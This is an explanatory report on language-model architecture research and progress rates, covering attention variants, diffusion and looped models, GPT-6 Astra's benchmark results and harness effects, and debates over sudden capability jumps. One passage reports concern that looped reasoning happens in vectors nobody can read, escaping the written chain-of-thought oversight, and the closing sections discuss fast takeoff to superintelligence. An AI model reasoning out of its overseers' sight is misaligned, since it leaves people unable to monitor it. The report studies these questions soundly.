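| Translating from English with the help of a grammar book | 44.8 | 27.2 |

A developer who looked only at the first three rows would have concluded that the windows cost nothing.

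These results seem to contradict Xiaomi's. Sun ruled out the obvious explanation, that MiniMax's heads had no way to attend to nothing. A better one is that MiniMax converted a model that had already been trained with full attention. According to Sun, the heads that search the whole text form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. If so, the table mainly shows that converting an already trained Transformer is difficult, and a model trained with windows from the start could do better.

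MiniMax's return to full attention was also brief. In June 2026 it released M3, which uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. In those layers, an indexer picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and the main attention covers only those. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) reports that a 109-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens with this method performed on par with one using full attention. At a million tokens, it needed 28 times less attention compute per token and generated text 7.6 times faster. MiniMax's experience is therefore still evidence against linear attention, but no longer evidence for full attention.

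### A task that needs quadratic time

*Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) proves a limit on how far anyone can reduce the computation required. It considers the problem of finding the two most similar documents in a collection. It represents each document as a list of ones and zeros that records which keywords from a fixed set the document contains, and measures similarity by the angle between two lists. The number of pairs grows from about 500,000 for a thousand documents to about 50 million for ten thousand.

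Many such problems can be solved without checking every pair, but Alman and Yu prove that the saving here can't be large. For any ε above zero, no algorithm can always solve the problem in time proportional to n^(2−ε), even if ℓ is tiny compared with n. The same holds for finding the least similar pair and for versions that accept an approximate answer. The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used but unproven conjecture that certain logic puzzles require close to exhaustive search.

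They also show that a single attention unit, with small networks before and after it, can decide whether any pair's similarity exceeds a given threshold. This is plausible because attention compares every position with every other. A model that runs in less than quadratic time can't decide this for large enough inputs, whatever its architecture.

The theorem concerns only the worst case as n grows without limit, and doesn't give a length at which real models would start to fail. It also limits only total computation. A linear-attention model could spend quadratic time on the problem by writing out a long enough chain of reasoning, and the proof doesn't rule out that it would succeed.

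Most importantly, the theorem doesn't apply to the hybrids in the table, because their full-attention layers take quadratic time, as do the indexers in their sparse ones. M3's indexer has a much smaller constant in front of n², which the proof doesn't rule out. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to combine both kinds of layer. Attention layers retrieve information, recurrent layers keep track of a changing state, and together they can solve some problems with less written reasoning.

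### Diffusion models: many tokens at once

Diffusion language models change the order in which a model generates text. In training, the developer hides a random fraction of the tokens in a passage and has the network predict them from the rest. To generate text, the model starts with a row of blanks. It fills in all of them, keeps the guesses it is most confident about, blanks out the others and repeats the process. If it keeps four tokens per round, a 256-token answer takes 64 rounds, compared with 256 steps when generating one token at a time.

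Keeping more tokens per round is faster but less reliable, because the model chooses them independently. If asked for an American city, it may assign similar probabilities to New York and Los Angeles and write "New Angeles". Every round must also process the whole passage, and the ordinary KV cache doesn't work because the text around each token keeps changing. Many newer versions therefore write one short block at a time, freezing each block before starting the next.

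LLaDA, which researchers at Renmin University and Ant Group released in 2025, has 8 billion parameters. Its developers found it comparable to ordinary models they had trained on the same data, using up to 10^23 FLOP of training compute. LLaDA 2.0 later reached 100 billion parameters, among the largest in the published work, but it started from an ordinary pretrained model. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion generated more than a thousand tokens a second. By Google's figures, it slightly beat the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on one coding test and trailed it by 16 points on GPQA Diamond.

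Diffusion language models may get more out of limited text. They train by filling in blanks, which fall in different places each time, so a model can keep learning from a passage it has already seen. A group at Carnegie Mellon found in 2025 that diffusion overtakes ordinary training when text is scarce and the developer has enough compute to repeat it many times. Diffusion takes more compute, so it suits developers who run out of text before they run out of compute.

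Diffusion hardly counts as a new architecture. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, is a Transformer without the mask that hides later positions. The changes are in the training task and the way the model produces text.

### Looped models: more computation before each word

A looped model runs the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. The output of each pass is the input to the next, so a model with 12 layers and four passes does as much computation as a 48-layer model but stores the parameters of only 12 layers. Some versions vary the number of passes from token to token.

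Looped models are appealing partly because they can reason without writing out their steps. A reasoning model has to express each intermediate step in tokens, and one token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The vectors that pass between loops hold thousands of numbers, but nobody can read them, whereas people can at least inspect a written chain of thought.

The main evidence on looping comes from ByteDance's 2025 Ouro models. The larger one has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and its developers reported that it matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. But it runs each token through its layers four times, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. By that measure, looping reduces the memory needed for parameters but saves little or no compute. Each pass also tends to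 need its own keys and values, which multiplies the size of the cache. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) tries to eliminate this extra memory use by sharing keys and values between passes.

Neither looped nor diffusion models have had a public test at anything like the scale of Kimi K3.

### Who is searching

OpenAI made the most conspicuous hire, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 Transformer paper and a technical co-lead of Google's Gemini. Shazeer announced the move on June 18, 2026, according to Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026). Less than two years earlier, Google had spent $2.7 billion on a deal that brought Shazeer back. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*, citing the data company Dealroom, reports that Shazeer will lead architecture research at OpenAI.

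Shazeer's record suggests that the search for a successor could include improving parts of existing networks as well as looking for something entirely new. His past improvements include an early and influential form of mixture of experts, the SwiGLU layer, and a way for attention heads to share keys and values. Ashish Vaswani, the first author of the Transformer paper, has also ended up at a big company. Nvidia hired the team behind his start-up, Essential AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

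Start-ups such as Jerry Tworek's Core Automation want to go further, but have published little that others can test. Pathway is an exception. In 2025 it described Dragon Hatchling, a network of simulated neurons whose connections strengthen when the neurons at both ends are active, so that memory builds up in the connections as the model reads. Mathematically, it is close to linear attention with a very large state. Pathway reported that Dragon Hatchling matched a GPT-2-style Transformer trained on the same data, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. This is a respectable start, but many other designs have matched GPT-2 at similar sizes.

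### Sutskever's argument and the reply

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known case for looking beyond current methods in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He describes an age of research from 2012 to 2020, followed by an age of scaling. Companies saw scaling as a low-risk way to spend money because more compute and data reliably gave a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and budgets are now so large that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform what models can do. He expects current methods to keep improving for a while and then level off, which would make this an age of research again.

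Sutskever's deeper claim is that models generalize far worse than people. He compares a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorized every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and is likely to have the better career. Training a model on more problems would only make it more like the first student. Sutskever adds that finding a better principle doesn't necessarily require the largest computers, since the Transformer experiments used no more than 64 GPUs from 2017.

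Sutskever's company depends on this being true, just as OpenAI's spending plans depend on the opposite. The argument also isn't specific to architecture, because a method that learns as much from 100 hours as today's methods do from 10,000 could be a new training procedure for an ordinary Transformer.

Sun had argued the other side a month earlier, writing that "scaling remains the name of the game". Sun thought that developers want efficient attention because compute is limited, and that anyone hoping to reach the same quality with fewer tokens would probably bet on something else. The Olmo experiment has since weakened the second point, because the hybrid reached the same quality with about half the tokens. Kimi K3 supports the first point. Moonshot made the model much larger, changed the attention, residual connections, experts, optimizer and data, and got a 2.5× gain from all these changes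 together.

So far, gains like these count against the prediction that current methods will level off, but they are too small to resolve the complaint about generalization. Halving the text a model needs is a good result for one change of architecture, but closing a gap of several thousandfold would take about twelve such halvings.

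## GPT-6 Astra and the jump of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games, the published score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. Changed test settings account for part of that rise, but OpenAI has disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how much of the rest came from architecture, pretraining or reinforcement learning.

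The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists results on which the new model barely improved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
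| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The two months between the releases of Sol and Astra are a poor measure of how fast OpenAI improves its models, because work on the two must have overlapped. On August 1, about three weeks after Sol's release, OpenAI credited an internal version of Astra with new mathematical results.

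### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays turn-based games without instructions. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. The test measures whether the model finishes and how many actions it takes. About 500 members of the public also played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

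*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, describes two sets of runs with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In a footnote, OpenAI describes this as changing two settings "to better match real-world performance".

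| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is therefore with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a rise of 55 points. The other 37 points of the jump came from the harness.

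The harness makes a large difference even when Astra's reasoning is off. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the gain presumably comes mostly from remembering more of the game. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 also went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia, although a model can clear a level without matching human efficiency. Running Sol with the Provider Adapter would show how much of Astra's 99.9% depends on the new model.

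With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls the model "a noticeable step-function change" in frontier capabilities, but doesn't claim it is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### How much a threshold could explain

Some of the remaining 55 points may reflect a threshold effect. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. A model that gets somewhat better at working out rules could therefore go from failing many games to playing them well.

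Astra's scores fit this idea. With the Standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low effort, only ten points above Sol's published result, and 62.7% at maximum effort. The network was the same in both cases, so a 45-point difference on this test can arise without any change in architecture or training.

Converting scores to log-odds, as Mertens and colleagues did, makes it easier to compare gains on easy and hard tests. The next table shows the converted scores for Astra and for a smaller Anthropic update, from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. OpenAI describes Claude Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards, so the comparison should also broadly apply to Mythos.

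| Benchmark | Log-odds gain, Sol to Astra | Log-odds gain, Fable 5 to 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 3.0 | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2.1 | unclear |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| AutomationBench | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| DeepSWE | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The FrontierMath entry is unclear because OpenAI's post gave Fable 5.1 three different scores at different times, between 78% and 87.8%, according to TNW.

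Astra's gains range from 0.1 to 3.0, whereas they would be similar if it had improved equally at everything and all the tests responded equally. But on the six tests with figures for both companies, OpenAI's and Anthropic's gains fall in almost the same order, with only ARC-AGI-2 and GPQA Diamond trading places. Perhaps some tests respond more strongly to any improvement, or both companies trained their models on similar kinds of task. Either could explain where Astra improved most without an architecture unique to OpenAI. However, Astra's gains were larger, and Anthropic could have changed its architecture too.

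### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI attributes Astra to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but doesn't say how much each contributed. The short section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions diverse datasets and reinforcement learning for reasoning, but doesn't give the architecture, model size or amount of compute.

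In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss these details but said that Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Speaking about AGI in general, he said that whether a system is a Transformer or something else is a detail. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI called the run its largest ever and said that other models played a significant role in supervising it.

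A larger run is therefore a well-supported part of the explanation, but its contribution is unknown. Training compute can't be calculated from the number of GPUs without the length of the run, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of the compute went to reinforcement learning. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sol, which might reflect a larger model or just a higher markup.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes progress mostly to compute in general. The essay describes new algorithms as largely "discoveries along the path of scaling" and says that "improved pretraining performance" has made models much smarter even without written reasoning. This supports pretraining as a cause, but a better architecture would also improve pretraining performance.

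There is also some evidence for reinforcement learning. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for this training, in which the model works from screenshots and chooses clicks and keystrokes. Astra's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen, rose from 76.9% to 92.7%, which is what such training should produce. Several of the largest gains in OpenAI's table are also on tasks where the model acts and a program can check the outcome. Raschka thinks better training recipes and data are the main reasons for Astra's success, though this is an outsider's judgment.

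### The report of a looped Transformer

Two days before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, the looped design in which a token passes through the same layers several times. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that safety researchers worried because nobody can read the reasoning inside the loops. OpenAI staff replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

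OpenAI hasn't explicitly confirmed that Astra has loops. In a statement that Raschka quotes, its chief scientist said only that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of steps that must run one after another to produce a token. Raschka considers looping highly likely, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four loops, but this depends on another guess about how deep the model would be without them.

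Even if the report is right, looping may have contributed little. Kahn cites studies in which looped models needed 50–90% less compute than standard ones. But in the September 2026 experiments that Raschka describes, looped models needed only an estimated 6.8–18% less training compute than standard models with about the same compute per token, total parameters and cache. That is a gain of about 1.07× to 1.22×. The gain could be larger at Astra's scale, since the experiments went up to only 54 billion parameters, but on present evidence looping is an incremental improvement.

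Outsiders have made this kind of inference before. A commenter on the forum post recalled speculation in the spring of 2026 that Claude Mythos was a looped model, based partly on a jump in its score on one graph-search test, and asked whether anyone had since confirmed or refuted it.

### Shorter written reasoning

Astra also uses about a third as many tokens as Sol on coding tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Astra may be doing the missing reasoning in hidden loops, but this is an inference.

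Raschka gives a good reason to doubt this. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens for similar performance. A more capable model has fewer mistakes to correct, so its reasoning can be shorter even if the architecture stays the same.

Tests in which the model answers without writing out its reasoning are more informative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the problems Astra can solve about half the time take people between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. The same researchers had previously predicted a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. Astra did much better on tasks that require many steps in sequence, as one would expect if the network had become deeper.

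A small increase in depth might be enough. Experiments cited in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* suggest that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of problem a model can solve this way. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply that length by about six. But the researchers aren't very confident in the ratio, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones. An ordinary Transformer with more layers would produce the same pattern, and better pretraining might too.

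In experiments that Raschka describes, looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information a model could store, so looping alone should do little for factual recall. Astra's accuracy on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test rose by four points. This suggests a larger model or better data, but the gain is too small to be strong evidence.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

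OpenAI could measure the effect of the architecture by training models with and without the reported loops on the same data, with the same recipe and compute. It would need to do this at several scales, because any advantage might grow with scale. It could also train both the old and new architectures on both the old and new data, as Patel and Han crossed recipes with corpora, to see how much the effect of one change depends on the other.

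Scores from before reinforcement learning would help separate the effect of that stage from the effect of pretraining. If Astra's base model was only slightly better than Sol's, most of the gain must have come after pretraining. A large gap would point to pretraining, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a larger run was enough to explain it unless OpenAI disclosed the compute and data.

Outsiders can run only a few of the relevant tests. They can put Sol and Astra in the same harness, or compare how the models perform without written reasoning, but neither test shows what changed inside the network.

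### Broad measures of capability

Astra scored only 0.3 points higher than Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, which seemed to show almost no progress. Within days, Artificial Analysis published results from a revised version with harder tasks, on which Astra scored 53, six points more than Sol. The models hadn't changed, so the size of the jump depends heavily on which tasks the index includes.

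On the revised index, Astra only tied with Claude Fable 5.1, at about 40% of the cost per task. It also did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of economically valuable work. Astra took 24 turns per task there, compared with Sol's 45, so it may sometimes stop too early.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers more benchmarks, and MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that Astra set a record on it. A record alone doesn't show a break from trend, since the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year and two months should add about 2.3 points. The uncertainty in a single model's score can be larger than that. Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, a 90% confidence interval of 142.6 to 147.3. To establish an acceleration, Astra would have to score far above the previous leader, or several later models would have to stay above the old trend line.

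Before Astra, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. At tenfold a year, horizons grow about 1.5-fold in two months, so Astra's could be 50% longer than Sol's and still be on trend. A measurement may take a while, because METR tests some models long after release and skips others, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

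## What each route implies for one year of progress

Some of the largest gains in AI arrived within months, while others took years to build up.

| Change | Who made it | Estimated gain in training efficiency | Time from invention to full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM (2017) | Google | 7× to 352×, depending on method and scale | Still growing after six years |
| Mixture of experts | Google, then DeepSeek and others | 2× to 20× | Years; models were still getting sparser in 2026 |
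| Chinchilla's split of compute (2022) | DeepMind | About 4× at Gopher's budget | One training run, once researchers had found the error |
| Reasoning training (2024) | OpenAI | About 10× on some benchmarks | Large gains within months |
| Muon optimizer (2024) | Contributors to the nanoGPT speedrun | Perhaps 2× | Under two years to reach large Chinese models |
| Latent, sparse and compressed attention (2024–2026) | DeepSeek | Small in training, but a cache 437 times smaller | More than two years, in several steps |
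| Recurrent layers mixed with attention | Ai2, Alibaba, Moonshot and others | 1.5× to 2× in one controlled test | Still spreading in 2026 |
| Better training text (2019–2025) | Many groups | 4× to 12× in small models | Six years of gradual gains |

The fastest large gains came from changes in training that developers could apply to models they already knew how to build. DeepSeek released its competitor to o1 four months after OpenAI's announcement, using a base model it had already trained. The Transformer may have brought a tenfold gain as soon as it appeared, but the rest of its advantage came only as budgets grew.

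### Yearly rates of software progress

Estimates of software progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, range from under 2× to more than 10×, and much of the disagreement is about what to count.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The published estimates Ho collected have central values between 3× and 20×, with error bars from about 1.1× to 300×. These estimates mostly reflect pretraining, whereas Ho's guess also covers post-training.

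One common method is to pick a level of ability and track how much compute models have used to reach it over time. With few models, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would make models 5^12, or about 244 million, times more efficient. Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 gives a less extreme estimate. gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU with the same training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of 2–5× a year.

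Ho finds it hard to explain a 10× yearly gain in efficiency by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two networks don't look that different. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent methods account for much of the gain that algorithms alone don't explain. Of the two, data probably matters more for the most recent progress, since abilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little.

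In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the rate of progress at about 4× a year in early 2025. He describes progress as a stream of "compute multipliers", with every frontier company regularly finding small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally one of about 10×. If these multiplied fully, eight small ones or two medium ones would be enough for a year at 4×.

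By this account, even a model with an unusual design can follow the ordinary trend. Amodei praised DeepSeek-V3's handling of the cache and its mixture of experts, but judged the model about a factor of two behind leading American models on the scaling curve. Given that gap and a year of progress at 4×, he argued, a training cost eight times lower than theirs would be "totally normal". Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, so his assessment isn't neutral, but the arithmetic is still a good reason not to treat every cheap model as a breakthrough.

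Byrnes disputes the figure of 4× a year in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Seven years at that rate would give about 16,000×, but Byrnes counts less than 10× since 2018 from the core learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer, or about 30% a year. Byrnes suspects double-counting. For example, when a lab buys more chips, communication between them might cut the share of their theoretical speed that it can use from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore the 60%, the lab might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but multiplying that gain by the growth in compute would count the new chips twice.

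A commenter replied that Amodei had given a rate for 2025, not for the previous seven years. Byrnes doubted that progress had sped up much, because the easiest improvements should come first. But far more people and money now go into finding improvements, which could outweigh that effect. Byrnes's 30% figure also leaves out data and reasoning training, so it conflicts with the higher figures less than it seems to.

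This estimate agrees well with a direct measurement. In Patel and Han's small models, better recipes gave 1.24× a year, better data gave 1.51×, and both together gave 1.57×, give or take about 0.08. Their experiment left out long contexts, better tokenizers and anything that helps only at large scale, so 1.57× is probably too low for a frontier lab.

Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1× a year covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, leaves out gains from better data and uses the LSTM as its baseline. It also depends on growing compute budgets. At a constant 10^16 FLOP, progress over the whole period comes to about 20×, or roughly 1.3× a year. That is slower than hardware improvement, since they expect hardware to become about 32 times more efficient in a decade under Moore's law.

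Refinements to the architecture and recipe alone therefore seem to give about 1.2× to 1.3× a year in small models. Rates of 4× or 10× at the frontier are possible once data, post-training and scale are included, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

### An illustrative year

Suppose a frontier lab finds twelve improvements in a year, each worth 1.2×. These numbers are invented, though they resemble Amodei's description. The improvements would multiply to 8.9×, but improvements overlap. In ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was about two-thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. The same discount would leave about 4.3× here.

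If training compute also grows at its historical rate of 4.1× a year, effective compute rises about 18-fold. A 10× step-change in the same year would make that about 180-fold.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to a score's log-odds. At that rate, the successor to a model that scored 50% at the start of the year would score about 73% without the step-change and about 86% with it. With the lower coefficient of 0.47 that they found among larger models, the two scores would be 64% and 74%.

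A 10× step-change equals only about ten months of the lab's ordinary progress, because an ordinary year already brings an 18-fold rise. That rise is about 1.25 powers of ten, and the step adds one power of ten. The next table repeats the calculation for the published rates, again with compute growing 4.1×.

| Yearly software gain | Rise in effective compute | Score after a year, from 50% | Ordinary progress equal to a 10× step |
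|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (Patel and Han) | 6.4× | 65% | 15 months |
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 8.6× | 68% | 13 months |
| 4× (Amodei) | 16× | 72% | 10 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 41× | 78% | 7 months |

A step-change stands out less when ordinary progress is faster. If Epoch AI's rate is right, seven months of ordinary progress would bring as much improvement as the first reasoning models did. At the lowest rate, there is more reason to look for a special cause when a model jumps ahead.

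Now suppose the lab has a 10% chance of a 10× step each year. This raises the average yearly gain, calculated on a logarithmic scale, only from 18-fold to 22-fold, and the expected score from 73% to about 74%. But it makes progress much harder to predict. Over ten years, there is a 35% chance of no step and a 26% chance of two or more, so two labs with the same odds could end up a hundredfold apart.

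The plain average of effective compute would rise much more, from 18-fold to 34-fold, because of the rare 180-fold years. Scores follow the logarithm of compute, so 22-fold is the better guide to a typical year.

The 10% is a guess, but a plausible one for architecture. From 2017 to 2026 there was one clear architectural step of this size, the Transformer, and one clear training step, reasoning models. Two steps are too few to establish a rate, and Amodei's remark about occasional 10× multipliers suggests that labs may have found others they haven't published.

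### Why a large step may start small

The 10× step in the example arrives all at once. A scale-dependent design could take years to give the same gain. When compute grows 4.1× a year, the efficiency of the large Transformers considered by Gundlach and colleagues rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Imagine a new design that only equals the best Transformer at today's largest budget, then pulls ahead at that rate:

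| Years after the design breaks even | Gain over the Transformer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1× |
| 1 | 1.6× |
| 2 | 2.7× |
| 3 | 4.3× |
| 5 | 11.5× |

In its first year, this design would be worth less than three of the lab's small improvements, even though it might eventually replace the Transformer. Observers would see a somewhat steeper trend and no obvious jump.

The gain also depends on how fast compute budgets grow. If compute only doubled each year, the same design's advantage would grow by about 27% a year and take nearly ten years to reach 10×. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore limit both the size of training runs and some of the benefit of the new design. Conversely, as compute grows, labs can keep getting more out of existing scale-dependent methods without inventing anything. Forethought takes this as moderate evidence that restricting algorithmic research would do little unless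 compute was restricted too.

Developers also have to learn how to train a new design well. The field took years to work out how best to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues expect that another architecture might take similar effort. Badly chosen settings in an early version could make the architecture look worse than it is.

The Transformer started better than the imagined design. In 2017 it translated better than the best earlier single models and needed five or six times less compute. A new architecture can give a large gain in its first year if it is already well ahead at budgets developers can afford.

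A new stage of training can spread through the field even faster. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $100,000 was "enough to get huge gains", because every company was still spending little on it. A company with a large budget can raise this spending a thousandfold by moving money and chips from other work, while total training compute, growing 4.1× a year, takes almost five years to increase that much.

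The best candidate for a large jump within one year is therefore a method that needs little compute at first, keeps improving with more, and works on existing models. Reasoning training met all three conditions. A new architecture usually doesn't meet the third, because developers have to train a model from scratch to use it.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

These calculations assume that future improvements will resemble past ones. Many researchers expect them to, even if another architecture eventually replaces the Transformer. A new technology often comes from a different line of work and starts out worse than the established one. People adopt it once it is slightly better for some purpose, so performance can rise smoothly even when the design changes completely.

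The history of language models fits this fairly well. Researchers had developed attention and residual connections before the Transformer combined them. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was worth nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, about 20% of the total over nine years. They found no clear slowdown after its release, whereas one might expect a slowdown if progress had depended on a single exceptional idea. But their method could hardly detect a gain that grows with scale.

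In *Foom & Doom 1*, by contrast, Byrnes (2025) doesn't expect language models ever to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes expects someone to discover a different way of learning that resembles the human brain's. Once a version of it seems relevant to human-level AI, Byrnes expects superintelligence within two years, possibly within a single training run.

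Byrnes's argument starts from the brain. A fairly small genome specifies it, and the same design lets people farm, do physics and write programs, none of which evolution prepared them for. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that huge amounts of compute and engineering compensate for its absence. An AI with that core might need a thousand times less training compute than the leading models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. One commenter put the 2025 price of 3 × 10^23 FLOP at about $200,000, so the smaller run would cost around $13,000.

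The suddenness comes from how a brain-like system would learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that kept such a system from superintelligence would also keep it from doing anything impressive. Most of the work would therefore come before anyone outside the field noticed, and the rest might take no more than 30 person-years.

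Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that weaker versions of the algorithm should come first. Researchers wouldn't find the most efficient version immediately, and they could combine early versions with language models or train them on human examples. He thought someone would probably automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. He also pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but building one still took years of research.

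Greenblatt uses Go to check how quickly a system passes through the human range. Based on a training curve for AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, going from a skilled player to far above the best human might take 30 to 300 times more compute. At the historical growth rate of training budgets, that increase would take about two and a half to four years. A design that started on a small computer could cover the same range much faster by moving to clusters that companies had already built for language models, so the Go comparison doesn't rule out a very fast rise.

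Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains through small changes, each of which has to be useful. If so, a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should give a partly capable AI. But researchers might not copy the parts in the order in which they evolved, and the copy might then do nothing until the last part is in place, like a steam engine being reassembled.

Byrnes's more recent work on language models is partly an attempt to test this disagreement. If developers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after finding the main idea, a new approach could reach nearly full strength quickly. If the gains come from thousands of small discoveries, it should improve more slowly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that the modest gains since the Transformer support the first possibility, but concedes that the analogy isn't strong evidence either way.

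The nanoGPT speedrun is evidence for the opposite view. Contestants started from an established design and still made training 31 times faster in under two years, mostly with small changes. Some of the speedup came from tuning the code for particular chips, which can yield only limited gains. But even if such improvements eventually run out, they could spread the gains from a new design over several years.

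Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has already found such a powerful method. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a simple idea can still be hard to find, and compares the method to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody had proved when Byrnes wrote, despite a $1 million prize. Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library or a search engine, and not to discover the next approach by themselves. He argues that even if they did, the greater problem would be what happens afterwards.

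On balance, the record favors gradual change. The two clearest step-changes in language models were large, but weaker versions came first, and competitors had time to respond. That record is weak evidence about a method that doesn't yet exist and might need far less data and compute. A forecast for the next year should therefore allow for a sudden jump without treating Byrnes's two-year figure as a measured rate. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that superintelligence would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

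### When AI does the research

Automated research could change the yearly rate of progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the point at which a company's AI systems could make as much research progress alone as its human researchers. Working together, the two groups might make ten times as much progress as the humans alone, because each would be strong where the other was weak.

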